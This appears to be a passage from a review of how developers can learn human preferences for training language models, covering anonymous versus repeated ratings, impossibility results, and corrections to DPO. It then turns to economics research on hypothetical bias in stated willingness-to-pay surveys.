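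*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how much average utility different training methods can lose in the worst case. Nash learning, which looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time against any other model's, has the best possible guarantee. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and its loss can be unlimited if developers do not draw the two answers in each comparison independently.

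### A survey question about electric cars

To test whether these problems occur with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues reanalysed surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. Shirali and colleagues divided them into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned towards neither party or declined to say (7%). They used the logit formula to estimate how much reward each group attached to each answer.

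The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third most popular answer in each group. The average reward put "not at all likely" first, which was the most popular answer among Republicans and the second most popular among people with no party leaning. Shifting a fifth of the sampling weight from some answers to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

Shirali and colleagues chose this question because it illustrates the problem. They also checked 1,519 questions from 19 surveys and found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough. But for most questions, the Borda count and the average reward produced the same ranking, perhaps because the political groups gave similar answers.

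These surveys are an imperfect test of what happens when people rate a language model, because nobody compared pairs of answers. Someone who says they are unlikely to buy an electric car is describing their plans rather than judging a response. The calculation also assumes that everyone in a political group has the same rewards. If Republicans differ among themselves, the estimated average reward could be wrong as well, and one answer per person would not reveal the error.

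### Why anonymous ratings cannot reveal the average reward

Populations with opposite average rewards can produce identical ratings, so a better training method could not solve this problem in general. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. In one population, everyone chooses A 60% of the time, so A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's for each person. In another, three quarters of people choose A 79.9% of the time, and the rest choose it 0.3% of the time. A still wins 60% of comparisons, but B's average reward is 0.42 higher because the minority prefers it so strongly.

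If each person gives one anonymous rating, a developer can learn only that A wins 60% of the time. As with the commuters, even unlimited ratings would not show which population they came from. Someone who picked A once would pick it again 60% of the time in the first population, but 80% of the time in the second. Aiyer and Shao explain that adding raters makes the estimate of the average chance of winning more precise, but the average reward depends on each person's own chance, which can be estimated only from repeated ratings from the same person.

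Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that no method can always recover how answers rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Their proof uses raters who always choose the answer they prefer. Procaccia and colleagues extended the result to raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model and showed that, even with two raters and two answers, the error in the estimated average rewards can be arbitrarily large. Shirali and colleagues then proved that the problem arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with its reward. For any number of answers, no method is guaranteed to find the right ranking more often than random guessing would.

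Shirali and colleagues give three proofs. The simplest starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and adds enough indifferent people that the original raters make up only 1% of the total. The average reward stays the same, but 99% of people now choose at random, so each answer wins between 49.5% and 50.5% of its comparisons. For any given sample size, a large enough multiplier makes the ratings impossible to distinguish from coin flips. Since this works for any original ranking, populations with different rankings can produce indistinguishable ratings, and no method can reliably recover the right ranking from them.

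Another proof, inspired by Procaccia and colleagues, uses the fact that disagreement can raise an average reward without changing the ratings. Suppose half the population chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and the other half chooses B two thirds of the time. A and B each win 50% of comparisons, and if everyone within each half is alike, their average rewards are equal. Now suppose the half favouring A is split equally between people who choose it 99% of the time and people who choose it 34.3% of the time. Together they still choose A two thirds of the time, so the ratings stay the same, but A's average reward across the whole population is now 0.64 higher than B's. If the same disagreement were instead among the people who favour B, B would have the higher average reward.

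The remaining proof uses Arrow's theorem, a result about voting. Roughly, a rule for ranking three or more options must copy one voter if it decides each pair using only the votes on that pair and never produces a cycle. A method that could learn the average ranking from comparisons could be applied to each pair separately, and its results would almost never form a cycle. A stronger version of Arrow's theorem implies that such a method would nearly always have to copy a single voter, but ranking by average reward takes everyone into account.

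Anonymous ratings do not reveal how much people disagree, either. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average error over the data, cannot recover the variance of people's rewards. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the possibility that some raters would have called the comparison a tie if the form had let them. A 60–40 split could come from people with lasting differences in preference, people who had no preference but had to choose, or both.

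### Assumptions that make the average reward recoverable

Developers can avoid the impossibility result by ruling out some populations in advance. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training ranks answers by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. This holds for all but some unusual distributions. People can still have different preferences, but every answer must be equally divisive. The offensive answer in the earlier example breaks this condition, because 90% of people have nearly the same opinion of it and 10% hate it.

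Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, instead assume that there are exactly two types of rater, each of whom follows the Bradley-Terry model. The two types' preferences can then be recovered in all but exceptional cases, provided there are enough different answers to compare. Because of this condition, the finding does not contradict the impossibility result, as Procaccia and colleagues explain. With only A and B to compare, the ratings would provide a single percentage, which is too little to determine both types' preferences and the size of each group. A developer would also need some reason to believe that there are exactly two types of rater.

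*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes how training penalises wrong predictions, and proves that the new method recovers the ranking by average reward under assumptions it describes as mild. In simulations with artificial raters based on real people, the method disagreed with the population's true preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. The assumptions must exclude cases like the one in which A wins 60% of comparisons but B has the higher average reward. A developer could not tell from anonymous ratings alone whether they were in such a case.

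### The case for a single reward

Some disagreement between raters reflects mistakes rather than different preferences. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a person asked two models who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and the other Cyril Ramaphosa. Even if some raters preferred the first answer, few people would want a model that told them what they expected to hear. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single model may be better than a personalised one where shared standards of truth or safety matter more than individual tastes. A single model is also the only option when the developer does not know which type of person is using it.

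With a single reward, developers also have fewer models to train and store than if they learned a separate one for each type of person, and they don't have to collect enough ratings from each type. Keeping ratings anonymous protects raters' privacy, particularly if the prompts concern politics, religion or health.

These are good reasons for giving everyone the same model, but weaker reasons for training it on anonymous ratings. A developer could learn how people differ and then train one model on their average reward. Privacy also doesn't require complete anonymity, since a developer can record that two ratings came from the same person without recording who that person is.

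Pooling ratings does not reliably protect shared standards of safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves together, without labels showing which instructions the raters had followed. They then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

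| Ratings used for training | Harmful answer gets the higher reward (%) | Agreement with raters on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |

The reward trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance on helpfulness, so some compromise was necessary. But the pooled reward scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of these prompts, even though the raters in the harmlessness half were asked to reject such answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced that share to 13.4% by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer and ranking answers by the bottom of that range. Agreement on helpfulness fell by only two points. Their method did not require knowing which instructions each rater had followed, but it relied on assumptions about how the scores were distributed.

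Shirali and colleagues tested how much accuracy developers lose by ignoring differences between people. They took pairs of answers from the same dataset and replaced the real ratings with those of three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous ratings agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for a reward model trained on labels that all three types agreed on. The same change raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7% for models trained with DPO.

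Pooling therefore gave the right answer most of the time in this test, although learning from all three types removed about two fifths of the reward model's errors. The test may understate how long it would take to collect ratings from all three types in practice. To get each label, the researchers repeatedly sampled ratings from all three simulated users until they agreed, and real raters would take much longer to do this. Length is also a simple preference, and the result might differ for political or moral questions on which people disagree more deeply.

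Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that even if developers knew each person's rewards, they would still have to decide how to combine them. Ratings reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to all of one person's rewards would not change that person's choices. But it could change who counts as worst off, and so which answer is best for the worst-off person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. They use equal weights, but say that the choice of weights is social and political, and that a policymaker might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

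Even with equal weights, it is unclear how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The Bradley-Terry model infers strength from consistency, so someone who chooses British over American spelling 99% of the time counts as having a stronger preference than someone who chooses the safer medical advice 90% of the time. The second person may care far more about the outcome but find it harder to tell which advice is safer.

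## Asking the same rater more than once

Even unlimited anonymous ratings cannot reveal the average reward or how much raters disagree. Developers can recover some of this information by asking some raters the same question twice and counting how often they give different answers.

### Three explanations of an even split

Suppose half of raters pick answer A and half pick answer B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota describe three populations that would produce this result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Every rater may lean towards A on some occasions and B on others. Half may always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. Or nobody may have a preference, and people pick at random because the form requires a choice.

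| | One answer per rater | Raters who contradict themselves when asked twice | Answers when the form allows "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | Half A, half B | 50% | Half A, half B |
| Raters are firmly divided | Half A, half B | 0% | Half A, half B |
| Nobody has a preference | Half A, half B | 50% | All "no preference" |

A developer would want to respond differently in each case. If everyone is torn, it makes sense to average out the variation. If raters are firmly divided, the developer might train different models for different people. If nobody has a preference, the developer might ask a more specific question. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only anonymous ratings to tell two of these populations apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

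### What a second answer measures

Each answer scores 1 if the rater picks A and −1 if they pick B. Let *m* be the average score a rater would get over many repetitions, so someone who picks A 90% of the time has an *m* of 0.8. Let μ and τ be the mean and variance of *m* across raters. Saravanan and colleagues call τ *persistent disagreement*. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of picking A, and 1 if half the raters always pick A and the other half always pick B.

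Now suppose that a rater answers twice, with scores Y₁ and Y₂, and that the first answer does not affect the second. The product Y₁Y₂ then averages *m*² for that rater. Averaging over all raters and subtracting μ² gives the covariance of the two answers:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[*m*²] − μ² = Var(*m*) = τ.

The developer can calculate this without knowing any individual's *m*, and without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

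The same result has a simpler form. The product of two scores is 1 if the answers match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is half of one minus the average product. For two different raters, the average product is μ². For the same rater asked twice, it is μ² + τ. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = (1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2.

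If two raters disagree 50% of the time and a single rater contradicts themselves 20% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points, so 60% of the disagreement between raters is persistent.

Repeated answers would also distinguish the two populations from the previous section in which A won 60% of anonymous comparisons. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time in both populations. Where everyone has the same preferences, people contradict themselves 48% of the time too, so τ is 0. Where there is a strongly opposed minority, people contradict themselves 24% of the time, and τ is 0.48.

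The same value of τ can describe quite different populations. If answers split evenly between A and B, a τ of 0.6 could mean that half of raters pick A 89% of the time and the other half pick B 89% of the time. It could also mean that 30% always pick A, 30% always pick B and 40% choose at random. A third answer from each rater would not distinguish these populations, because 70% of raters in both would give the same answer all three times. With four answers, 62% of raters in the first population and 65% in the second would give the same answer every time.

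The value of τ does not determine the average reward either. In the earlier example, the 10% of raters who found an answer offensive would almost always reject it both times, however strongly they disliked it.

### Allowing "no preference"

People who are torn and people who have no preference contradict themselves equally often, so repeated answers cannot distinguish them. In the example where τ is 0.6, between 0% and 40% of answers could come from people without a preference. If the form allows "no preference", the developer can observe that percentage directly. The developer still needs to ask each rater more than once, because the option alone would not distinguish torn raters from those who hold firm but opposing preferences.

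Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference pick each answer equally often when forced to choose. If they don't, we can't be sure which answer more people prefer. Suppose 30% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and the other 30% have no preference and always pick the first answer. If A always comes first, it wins 60% of comparisons even though more people prefer B. Developers can prevent this by randomising the order. They also need to randomise it again when they repeat the question, or people who always pick the first answer will seem to have a firm preference.

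A rater who chooses "no preference" may think the answers are equally good or may be unable to compare them. A form with a separate box for each reason would show how common each one is. Asking the same raters again with this form would also show whether the same people tend to have no preference each time.

### When the second answer depends on the first

The formula for τ assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their preferences, which can fail if raters remember their first answer. Suppose every rater is torn, but half remember their first answer and repeat it. Only 25% of raters would then contradict themselves, while two different raters would disagree 50% of the time, so the formula would give a τ of 0.5 when the true value is 0.

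If the developer waits longer to avoid this and people's preferences change in the meantime, the formula will understate how firmly people were divided when they first answered.

Raters can also disagree persistently without having different values. One may always reward brevity and another always reward detail because they read the instructions differently. Saravanan and colleagues note that their method would count this as persistent disagreement too. Rewriting the instructions might remove the disagreement, whereas training a separate model for each rater would preserve the misunderstanding.

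### How often raters contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test on how language models should use stored information about a user. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When they had originally found one answer only slightly better, they chose the same answer in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. They chose the same answer in 34 of the other 46 comparisons (74%).

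The remaining 32% may include people who switched to "about the same" as well as people who reversed their choice. If they all reversed, persistent disagreement across these comparisons could average at most 0.36, even if raters had split evenly on every comparison. With only ten participants, the true rate of contradiction could be quite different. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

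The researchers responded by testing their models only on comparisons where people found one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out those where people were closest to indifferent.

Other evidence suggests that much apparent disagreement comes from people who see little difference between the answers. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of raters judged the same 209 pairs and could call the answers equally good. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group had a preference and the other did not. If both groups had been forced to choose, they would have given opposite verdicts on some of these pairs. Many of the questions concerned knowledge, logic or mathematics, so we might expect more opposite verdicts on matters of taste. The test compared different groups, so it does not show how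 often one rater would change their mind.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using raters' inconsistency to check whether their ratings reflect real preferences, and reports that inconsistency varies between subject areas. A high rate of inconsistency would be a reason to distrust individual ratings, but would not by itself show whether raters were torn, careless or indifferent.

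### The cost of repeated ratings

Each repeat uses a rating that the developer could have collected on a new comparison. Saravanan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting mostly anonymous ratings and repeating only a small subset. Their variance formula implies that, if raters split evenly and τ is 0.6, having about 250 people answer the same question twice would put the estimate within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time, as long as many other people had answered it once. Their guarantee for any population requires much more data, about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 anonymous ratings per question.

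Few developers could afford that for every comparison in a large dataset. But the formula for the gap also holds for averages, so they could estimate average persistent disagreement from three ratings per question, two from one person and one from another. This would tell them whether disagreement is mostly persistent across a group of prompts, such as political ones, but not whether it is for any particular prompt.

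In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a computer could identify when to average out disagreement, when to personalise and when to ask for more information. With 512 anonymous ratings per question alone, it did little better than chance. Adding up to 64 repeats helped it identify firmly divided raters, and up to 64 ratings with a "no preference" option helped it identify people without a preference. It needed both to identify all three cases reliably. The simulated raters followed the proofs' assumptions exactly, so these results confirm the mathematics but do not show how well the method would work with people who remember their answers.

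Repeats can also help developers check the quality of raters' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme where a company shows raters some items twice and pays them according to how often they agree with themselves. This can be more informative than comparing them with an expert, particularly when people are evenly divided, because a careful rater may well disagree with the expert. However, paying for consistency gives raters a reason to remember and repeat their first answers, or to follow a simple rule such as always choosing the longer option. If the company also used these repeats to estimate persistent disagreement, it would probably overestimate it.

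### Correcting DPO with two ratings from each person

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of ratings by the same person to make DPO less sensitive to disagreement. For two answers, let *d* be the average difference in reward across people and V the variance of that difference. Standard DPO assumes that a share σ(*d*) of raters will prefer the first answer. The corrected version uses

σ(*d*) + ½ σ″(*d*) V,

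where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. This derivative is negative when *d* is positive, so disagreement pulls the predicted share back towards 50%.

The developer estimates V by dividing the variance in people's chances of choosing the first answer by σ′(*d*)², where σ′ is the slope of σ. That variance is τ/4, because chances run from 0 to 1 while the scores used earlier run from −1 to 1. So the correction depends on τ, which repeated answers measure.

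But raters don't have to see the same comparison twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person, then use it to predict how often someone would make the same choice twice. This avoids raters remembering a previous answer, but the model has to extrapolate from different comparisons to identical ones.

In the earlier example of short, medium and long summaries, short summaries have an average reward 0.33 higher than medium ones. Standard DPO would therefore predict that 58.3% of raters prefer the short one, but only 49.7% do. With the true variance of 3.56, the corrected formula predicts 51.1%. With the variance estimated only from people's choices, which is 1.76, it predicts 54.7%. This estimate is too low because choices understate strong preferences.

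Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible answers and three equally large groups of raters. Standard DPO favoured a compromise answer, although the average reward was highest for answers on either side of it. The corrected version favoured those higher-reward answers, and came closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory recommends. A developer working with real raters would not know the true average reward, and so could not tell how much to strengthen the correction.

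They report no other test of the correction. Their improvements on a real language model, described in the previous section, came from a different method that needs ratings from every type of user. The correction is also an approximation, and more data would not remove its error. When people disagree very strongly, the formula can produce a negative probability, which the training procedure replaces with a small positive number.

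### Choosing among three answers

Developers can also learn more from each person by offering three answers instead of two. In the red bus example, commuters would split evenly between any two options, so choices between pairs could not reveal that the buses are near substitutes. Offering all three options would reveal it, because half of the commuters would choose the car, rather than a third.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They assume that the rewards people attach to different options follow a joint normal distribution. Choices between pairs are then compatible with infinitely many patterns of correlation between these rewards, but people's favourites out of three options determine the pattern, apart from an arbitrary scale and zero point.

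*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies a similar idea to types of rater. Suppose that half of raters like long answers and half like short ones just as strongly. Raters then split evenly on every pair of answers, as they would if nobody cared about length. The table shows what happens with a short, a medium and a long answer if each group gives its favourite a reward of 3, the medium answer 0 and the remaining answer −3.

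| | Choose short (%) | Choose medium (%) | Choose long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Half like long answers, half like short ones | 47.6 | 4.7 | 47.6 |

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that, with unlimited raters, a single choice among three answers from each rater can determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as its length or politeness, and that each person chooses according to the logit formula. It also requires that the features vary enough between answers, that the answers shown don't depend on the rater's preferences, and that extreme preferences aren't too common.

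These assumptions are stronger than those behind the covariance formula. If people tend to avoid middle options for reasons unrelated to length, for example, the developer could wrongly conclude that the population is divided.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user chose once, from either two or three phrases. An algorithm then sorted users into types and trained a model for each type. With three options instead of two, the best model's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. It fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%, for the third. Models trained on much more data with the true types labelled reached 71% to 77%. Some of the gain may have come from having more data, since someone who picks a favourite from three has in effect judged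 two pairs.

Larger sets of answers require many more three-way choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that learning all the correlations accurately requires every pair of answers to appear together in enough of these choices. A set of 1,000 answers has almost 500,000 pairs.

A single choice among three also cannot show whether a preference lasts. The shares in the table would be the same if every person wanted long answers on some days and short ones on others. A developer deciding whether to give people different models would need to ask each person more than once.

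If each person makes enough different comparisons, a developer can learn that person's preferences even if each comparison has only two options. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons must grow with the number of features in the reward function, which could be very large for a language model. Fewer may be enough if people fall into a few types. In another of their tests, each simulated user gave 32 answers based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Without country labels, the algorithm came within three percentage points of the accuracy of models trained with them. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers also came that close, so personalisation could do little to improve accuracy in this test.

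## Hypothetical payments compared with real payments

A rater who gives the same answer every time may still choose differently when the choice has consequences. Economists have studied this mainly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay.

Much of this research concerns *contingent valuation*, a survey method for putting a money value on things that nobody buys, such as an unspoilt coastline. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes a survey done after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. From it, Carson and colleagues estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion in total to avoid a similar spill. Other economists put the direct loss from missed recreation in the area at about $4 million. Most of the survey estimate was *passive use value*, the value people place on somewhere they may never visit. People rarely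 have a chance to pay for this, so economists cannot infer it from their purchases.

### How researchers ask

Researchers can ask an *open-ended* question about the most a person would pay, or offer a *payment card* that lists amounts to choose from. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes a third format, the single yes-or-no question, as the dominant one. Interviewers typically describe a plan and a tax that would fund it, then ask each person to say yes or no at one price.

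The researcher assigns each person a price at random. Suppose that 70% say yes at $20, 50% at $50 and 20% at $100. If anyone who would pay a higher price would also pay a lower one, 30% of people value the plan at less than $20, 20% at $20 to $50, 30% at $50 to $100, and 20% at $100 or more. If everyone's value is at the bottom of their range, with zero as the lowest, the average is $39. The true average could be much higher, depending on how much the last group would pay. The researcher learns far less about each person, since someone who refused at $50 might value the plan at $49 or at nothing.

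In a *choice experiment*, people choose between options that differ in several ways, including price. If a driver would pay a toll of at most £2 to save ten minutes, the researcher infers that the driver values time at £12 an hour.

### Finding real payments to compare

Researchers need real payments as a benchmark to measure hypothetical bias. In a between-group comparison, they divide people into two groups, ideally at random, and only one group has to pay. In a within-person comparison, the same people answer a hypothetical question and then face a real one. This can reveal each person's error, but people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

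The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found less bias in within-person comparisons, as we would expect if people were trying to be consistent. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found almost no difference. Stated payments averaged 3.3 times real ones in within-person comparisons and 3.1 times in between-group comparisons.

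The real payments are often somewhat artificial too. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues sort the benchmarks by realism. In their example of drivers choosing a route, people at the less realistic end drive in a simulator and pay real tolls. At the other end, researchers use mobile phone records of people who do not know their routes are being studied. Of the choice experiments in the review, 39 used a simulator-type benchmark and only seven observed people in natural conditions. Haghani and colleagues therefore define hypothetical bias as a deviation from choices in a *more realistic* setting, which need not be a natural one.

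Their definition also allows for errors in either direction. People usually overstate what they would pay for goods, but Haghani and colleagues cite evidence that surveys tend to understate how much travellers value their time.

### How large the bias is

Two other reviews estimate the average size of the bias. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, screened more than 500 articles and analysed 131 studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* updates earlier reviews with a different statistical model. The table shows the ratio of stated payments to real ones.

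| Review | Data | Stated payment divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 comparisons from 28 studies | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | About 2 |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 observations from 87 studies | About 2 |
| Kanya and colleagues, simple average | 84 comparisons | 3.2 |
| Kanya and colleagues, weighted by precision | 54 comparisons | 1.79 |

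Murphy and colleagues' mean is almost twice their median because people greatly overstated what they would pay in a few comparisons. Suppose five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.45 and 8. The median would be 1.35 and the mean 2.6, even though four of the five ratios are below 1.5. The actual ratios are similarly skewed, ranging from 0.76 to 25.08. The median therefore better describes a typical comparison.

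Kanya and colleagues were particularly interested in health, but their average ratio of 3.2, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8, covers all kinds of goods. The ratio averaged 1.75 in the nine health comparisons, 5.99 in the 23 environmental ones, and 2.27 in the other 52, which mostly concerned consumer goods. In the most extreme case, men said they would pay an average of $72.22 to protect rainforest, while men who faced a real request paid an average of $6.14. The carbon offset survey that List describes had a ratio of about 12.5, just above the top of Kanya and colleagues' range.

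The health figure may reflect differences in question format as well as hypothetical bias. About 90% of the health comparisons used different formats for the stated and real payments, such as a series of bids in the survey and a single take-it-or-leave-it price in the sale. Murphy and colleagues avoided this problem by including only studies that used the same format for both.

Kanya and colleagues' weighted average is lower than their simple average partly because it gives more weight to precise studies. It also leaves out 30 comparisons that lacked the necessary statistics. The remaining ratios still varied far more than chance would explain, so no single correction would suit every survey. Dividing all stated payments by two would overcorrect in more than half of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons and correct far too little for the rainforest.

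A correction that varies with the stated amount might be more accurate. Murphy and colleagues found more bias when stated payments were larger, but the pattern depends on the model. One model predicts almost no overstatement at $10 and a ratio of stated to real payments of 2 at $32.50, while a simpler model predicts a ratio of 1.84 at about $7. Part of the pattern may also be an artefact, because overstating raises both the stated payment and the ratio.

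### Why people overstate

Economists have no agreed explanation for hypothetical bias. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) notes that the standard theory of these surveys does not account for the bias, and so gives little guidance about when to expect it. In that review, taking into account the familiarity of the task and the cues in the setting improved predictions of the bias.

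One possible cause is that saying yes costs nothing and lets people feel generous. Another is that people who are unsure whether they would pay may say yes when no money is at stake. People asked about one forest may also forget what else they could spend the money on, such as other forests or rent. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they had to name an amount, and suggest this forgetfulness as a reason. In Kanya and colleagues' data, the average ratio was 5.1 when the hypothetical question was open-ended and 3.1 when it asked for a yes or no.

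Some researchers blamed the bias on the use of students, who have little money to spend. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, but nearly all the students took part in group sessions, so the group setting could have caused the difference. Penn and Hu, who used many more studies, found that students were no less reliable than other people.

### Cheap talk and certainty questions

A *cheap talk* script warns survey respondents, before they answer, that people often overstate what they would pay, and asks them not to. Penn and Hu found that such scripts closed 41% of the gap between stated and real payments (reported in Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend*). Their separate review of 67 studies found that the scripts lowered stated values by about 20% (Penn and Hu, 2019, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical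 Bias*). The two results agree. If people say $20 and pay $10, closing 41% of the gap lowers the stated amount to $15.90, about 20% less.

A lower answer is not necessarily more accurate. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, object that a warning about other people's answers may change what respondents believe about the plan. Respondents might conclude that previous buyers regretted their purchase, or that many people will avoid paying, and either belief could lower their answers even if they had been telling the truth. Carson and Groves have fewer objections to a softer script that only asks people to consider whether they could afford the payment. Penn and Hu's 2019 review offers some support for cheap talk, because the method worked better where the actual bias was larger. A script that made everyone name a lower amount would have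 had a similar effect whether or not there was any bias.

With *certainty questions*, people who say yes then report how sure they are, and the researcher can count unsure answers as no. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would buy a product but only 35 of them are very sure, and 35 out of 100 people in another group actually buy it. Counting only the very sure answers as yes would remove the whole gap. Crane reports that this method closed 99% of the gap in Penn and Hu's analysis.

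The researcher has to decide how sure people must be to count as buyers. Choosing the cutoff that best matches real purchases requires data on those purchases, and it partly guarantees the close match. The totals could also match even if some of the 35 very sure people would not buy, as long as an equal number of unsure people would.

Haghani and colleagues list many other remedies, including asking people to swear an oath of honesty, reminding them of their budget and giving them time to think. They conclude that these remedies generally reduce bias, although results vary, and they recommend using at least one in every choice experiment.

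### Telling people that their answers matter

A researcher can also tell people that their answers may influence a real decision. Crane reports that such *consequentiality* statements closed 95% of the gap. Carson and Groves regard consequentiality as more than a way to improve hypothetical questions, because if people care about a decision and believe their answers might affect it, answering the survey is a choice with consequences that economists can analyse like any other.

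Answering honestly can be the best strategy for a yes-or-no question about a public plan. A household that values a plan at $60 would be $20 better off if the tax is $40 and $20 worse off if it is $80. Since a yes makes the plan more likely, the household should say yes at $40 and no at $80. This holds however little one answer influences the outcome and whatever other people say. If the answer has no influence, the household has no financial reason to prefer either answer, and economic theory makes no prediction.

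The argument requires that everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead, and that the answer would not affect later offers. When these conditions fail, Carson and Groves can often predict the direction of the error:

- If a charity asks whether people would donate, someone who wants the project has a reason to say yes, which encourages the charity to start a campaign, and then let others pay.
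- If a company asks about a new product, saying yes makes it more likely that the product will go on sale, and the person can decide later whether to buy it.
- If the product is already on sale, saying no may encourage the company to lower its price.

Offering a third option can also give people a reason not to choose the plan they like best. Someone who likes plan C best, then A, then B, might choose A to stop B if they think C is unlikely to win.

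Sun, in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, considers people who believe that the survey matters but doubt that the government will deliver the plan it describes. If the tax is certain but the plan has only a 50% chance of happening, a household that values the plan at $60 should refuse to pay $40, because the expected benefit is only $30. Researchers commonly treat such refusals as protests and discard or adjust them. Sun argues that they can be rational, because people are valuing what they expect to receive, which may be less than the plan the researcher described.

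### Whether the answers reflect preferences at all

Carson and Groves reject much of the evidence on hypothetical bias. Experimenters often tell one group that their answers will have no effect, then compare those answers with the choices of people who have to pay. Carson and Groves call such tests "completely useless" for judging surveys that people expect to matter. They also question whether real payments are the right benchmark. Suppose someone values a nature reserve at $50, promises $80 in a survey to encourage a fundraising campaign, and then gives $10 because others will pay. The gap between promise and payment is $70, but the survey answer overstated the reserve's value to that person by only $30.

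In a paper also titled *Contingent Valuation*, from the same journal issue as Carson's, Hausman (2012) believes that respondents often have no stable value to report and, when they don't, are essentially "inventing their answers on the fly". He points to three long-standing problems. People overstate what they would pay, they demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers change too little with the amount they would get. He considers the last the hardest to solve.

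Hausman proposes a test that asks one group how much they would pay to save Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground. A second group would be told that Prince William Sound was already safe and asked how much they would pay to save another, fictitious sound. A third would be asked how much they would pay to save both. The first two amounts should add up to the third, but Hausman expects all three groups to name similar amounts. If each named $60, the first two amounts would add up to $120, twice what the third group would pay to save both.

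Carson replies that people's answers to well-designed surveys do vary with quantity. In a frequently cited survey, shoppers said they would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. But they also read that these numbers were much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so they may have thought the differences unimportant. When another researcher repeated the survey with 1% and 10% of the population, people said they would pay substantially more to save the larger share. Carson counted 30 tests in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts of something. In two large surveys, people valued the larger option at almost double the smaller one.

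These tests show that people take quantity into account, but not that their answers change by the right amount. Hausman's stricter adding-up test checks the amount. Carson replies that students failed a similar test with coffee and pizza, which they bought regularly. This weakens the case against surveys in particular, though it might mean that people's purchases do not reflect stable values either.

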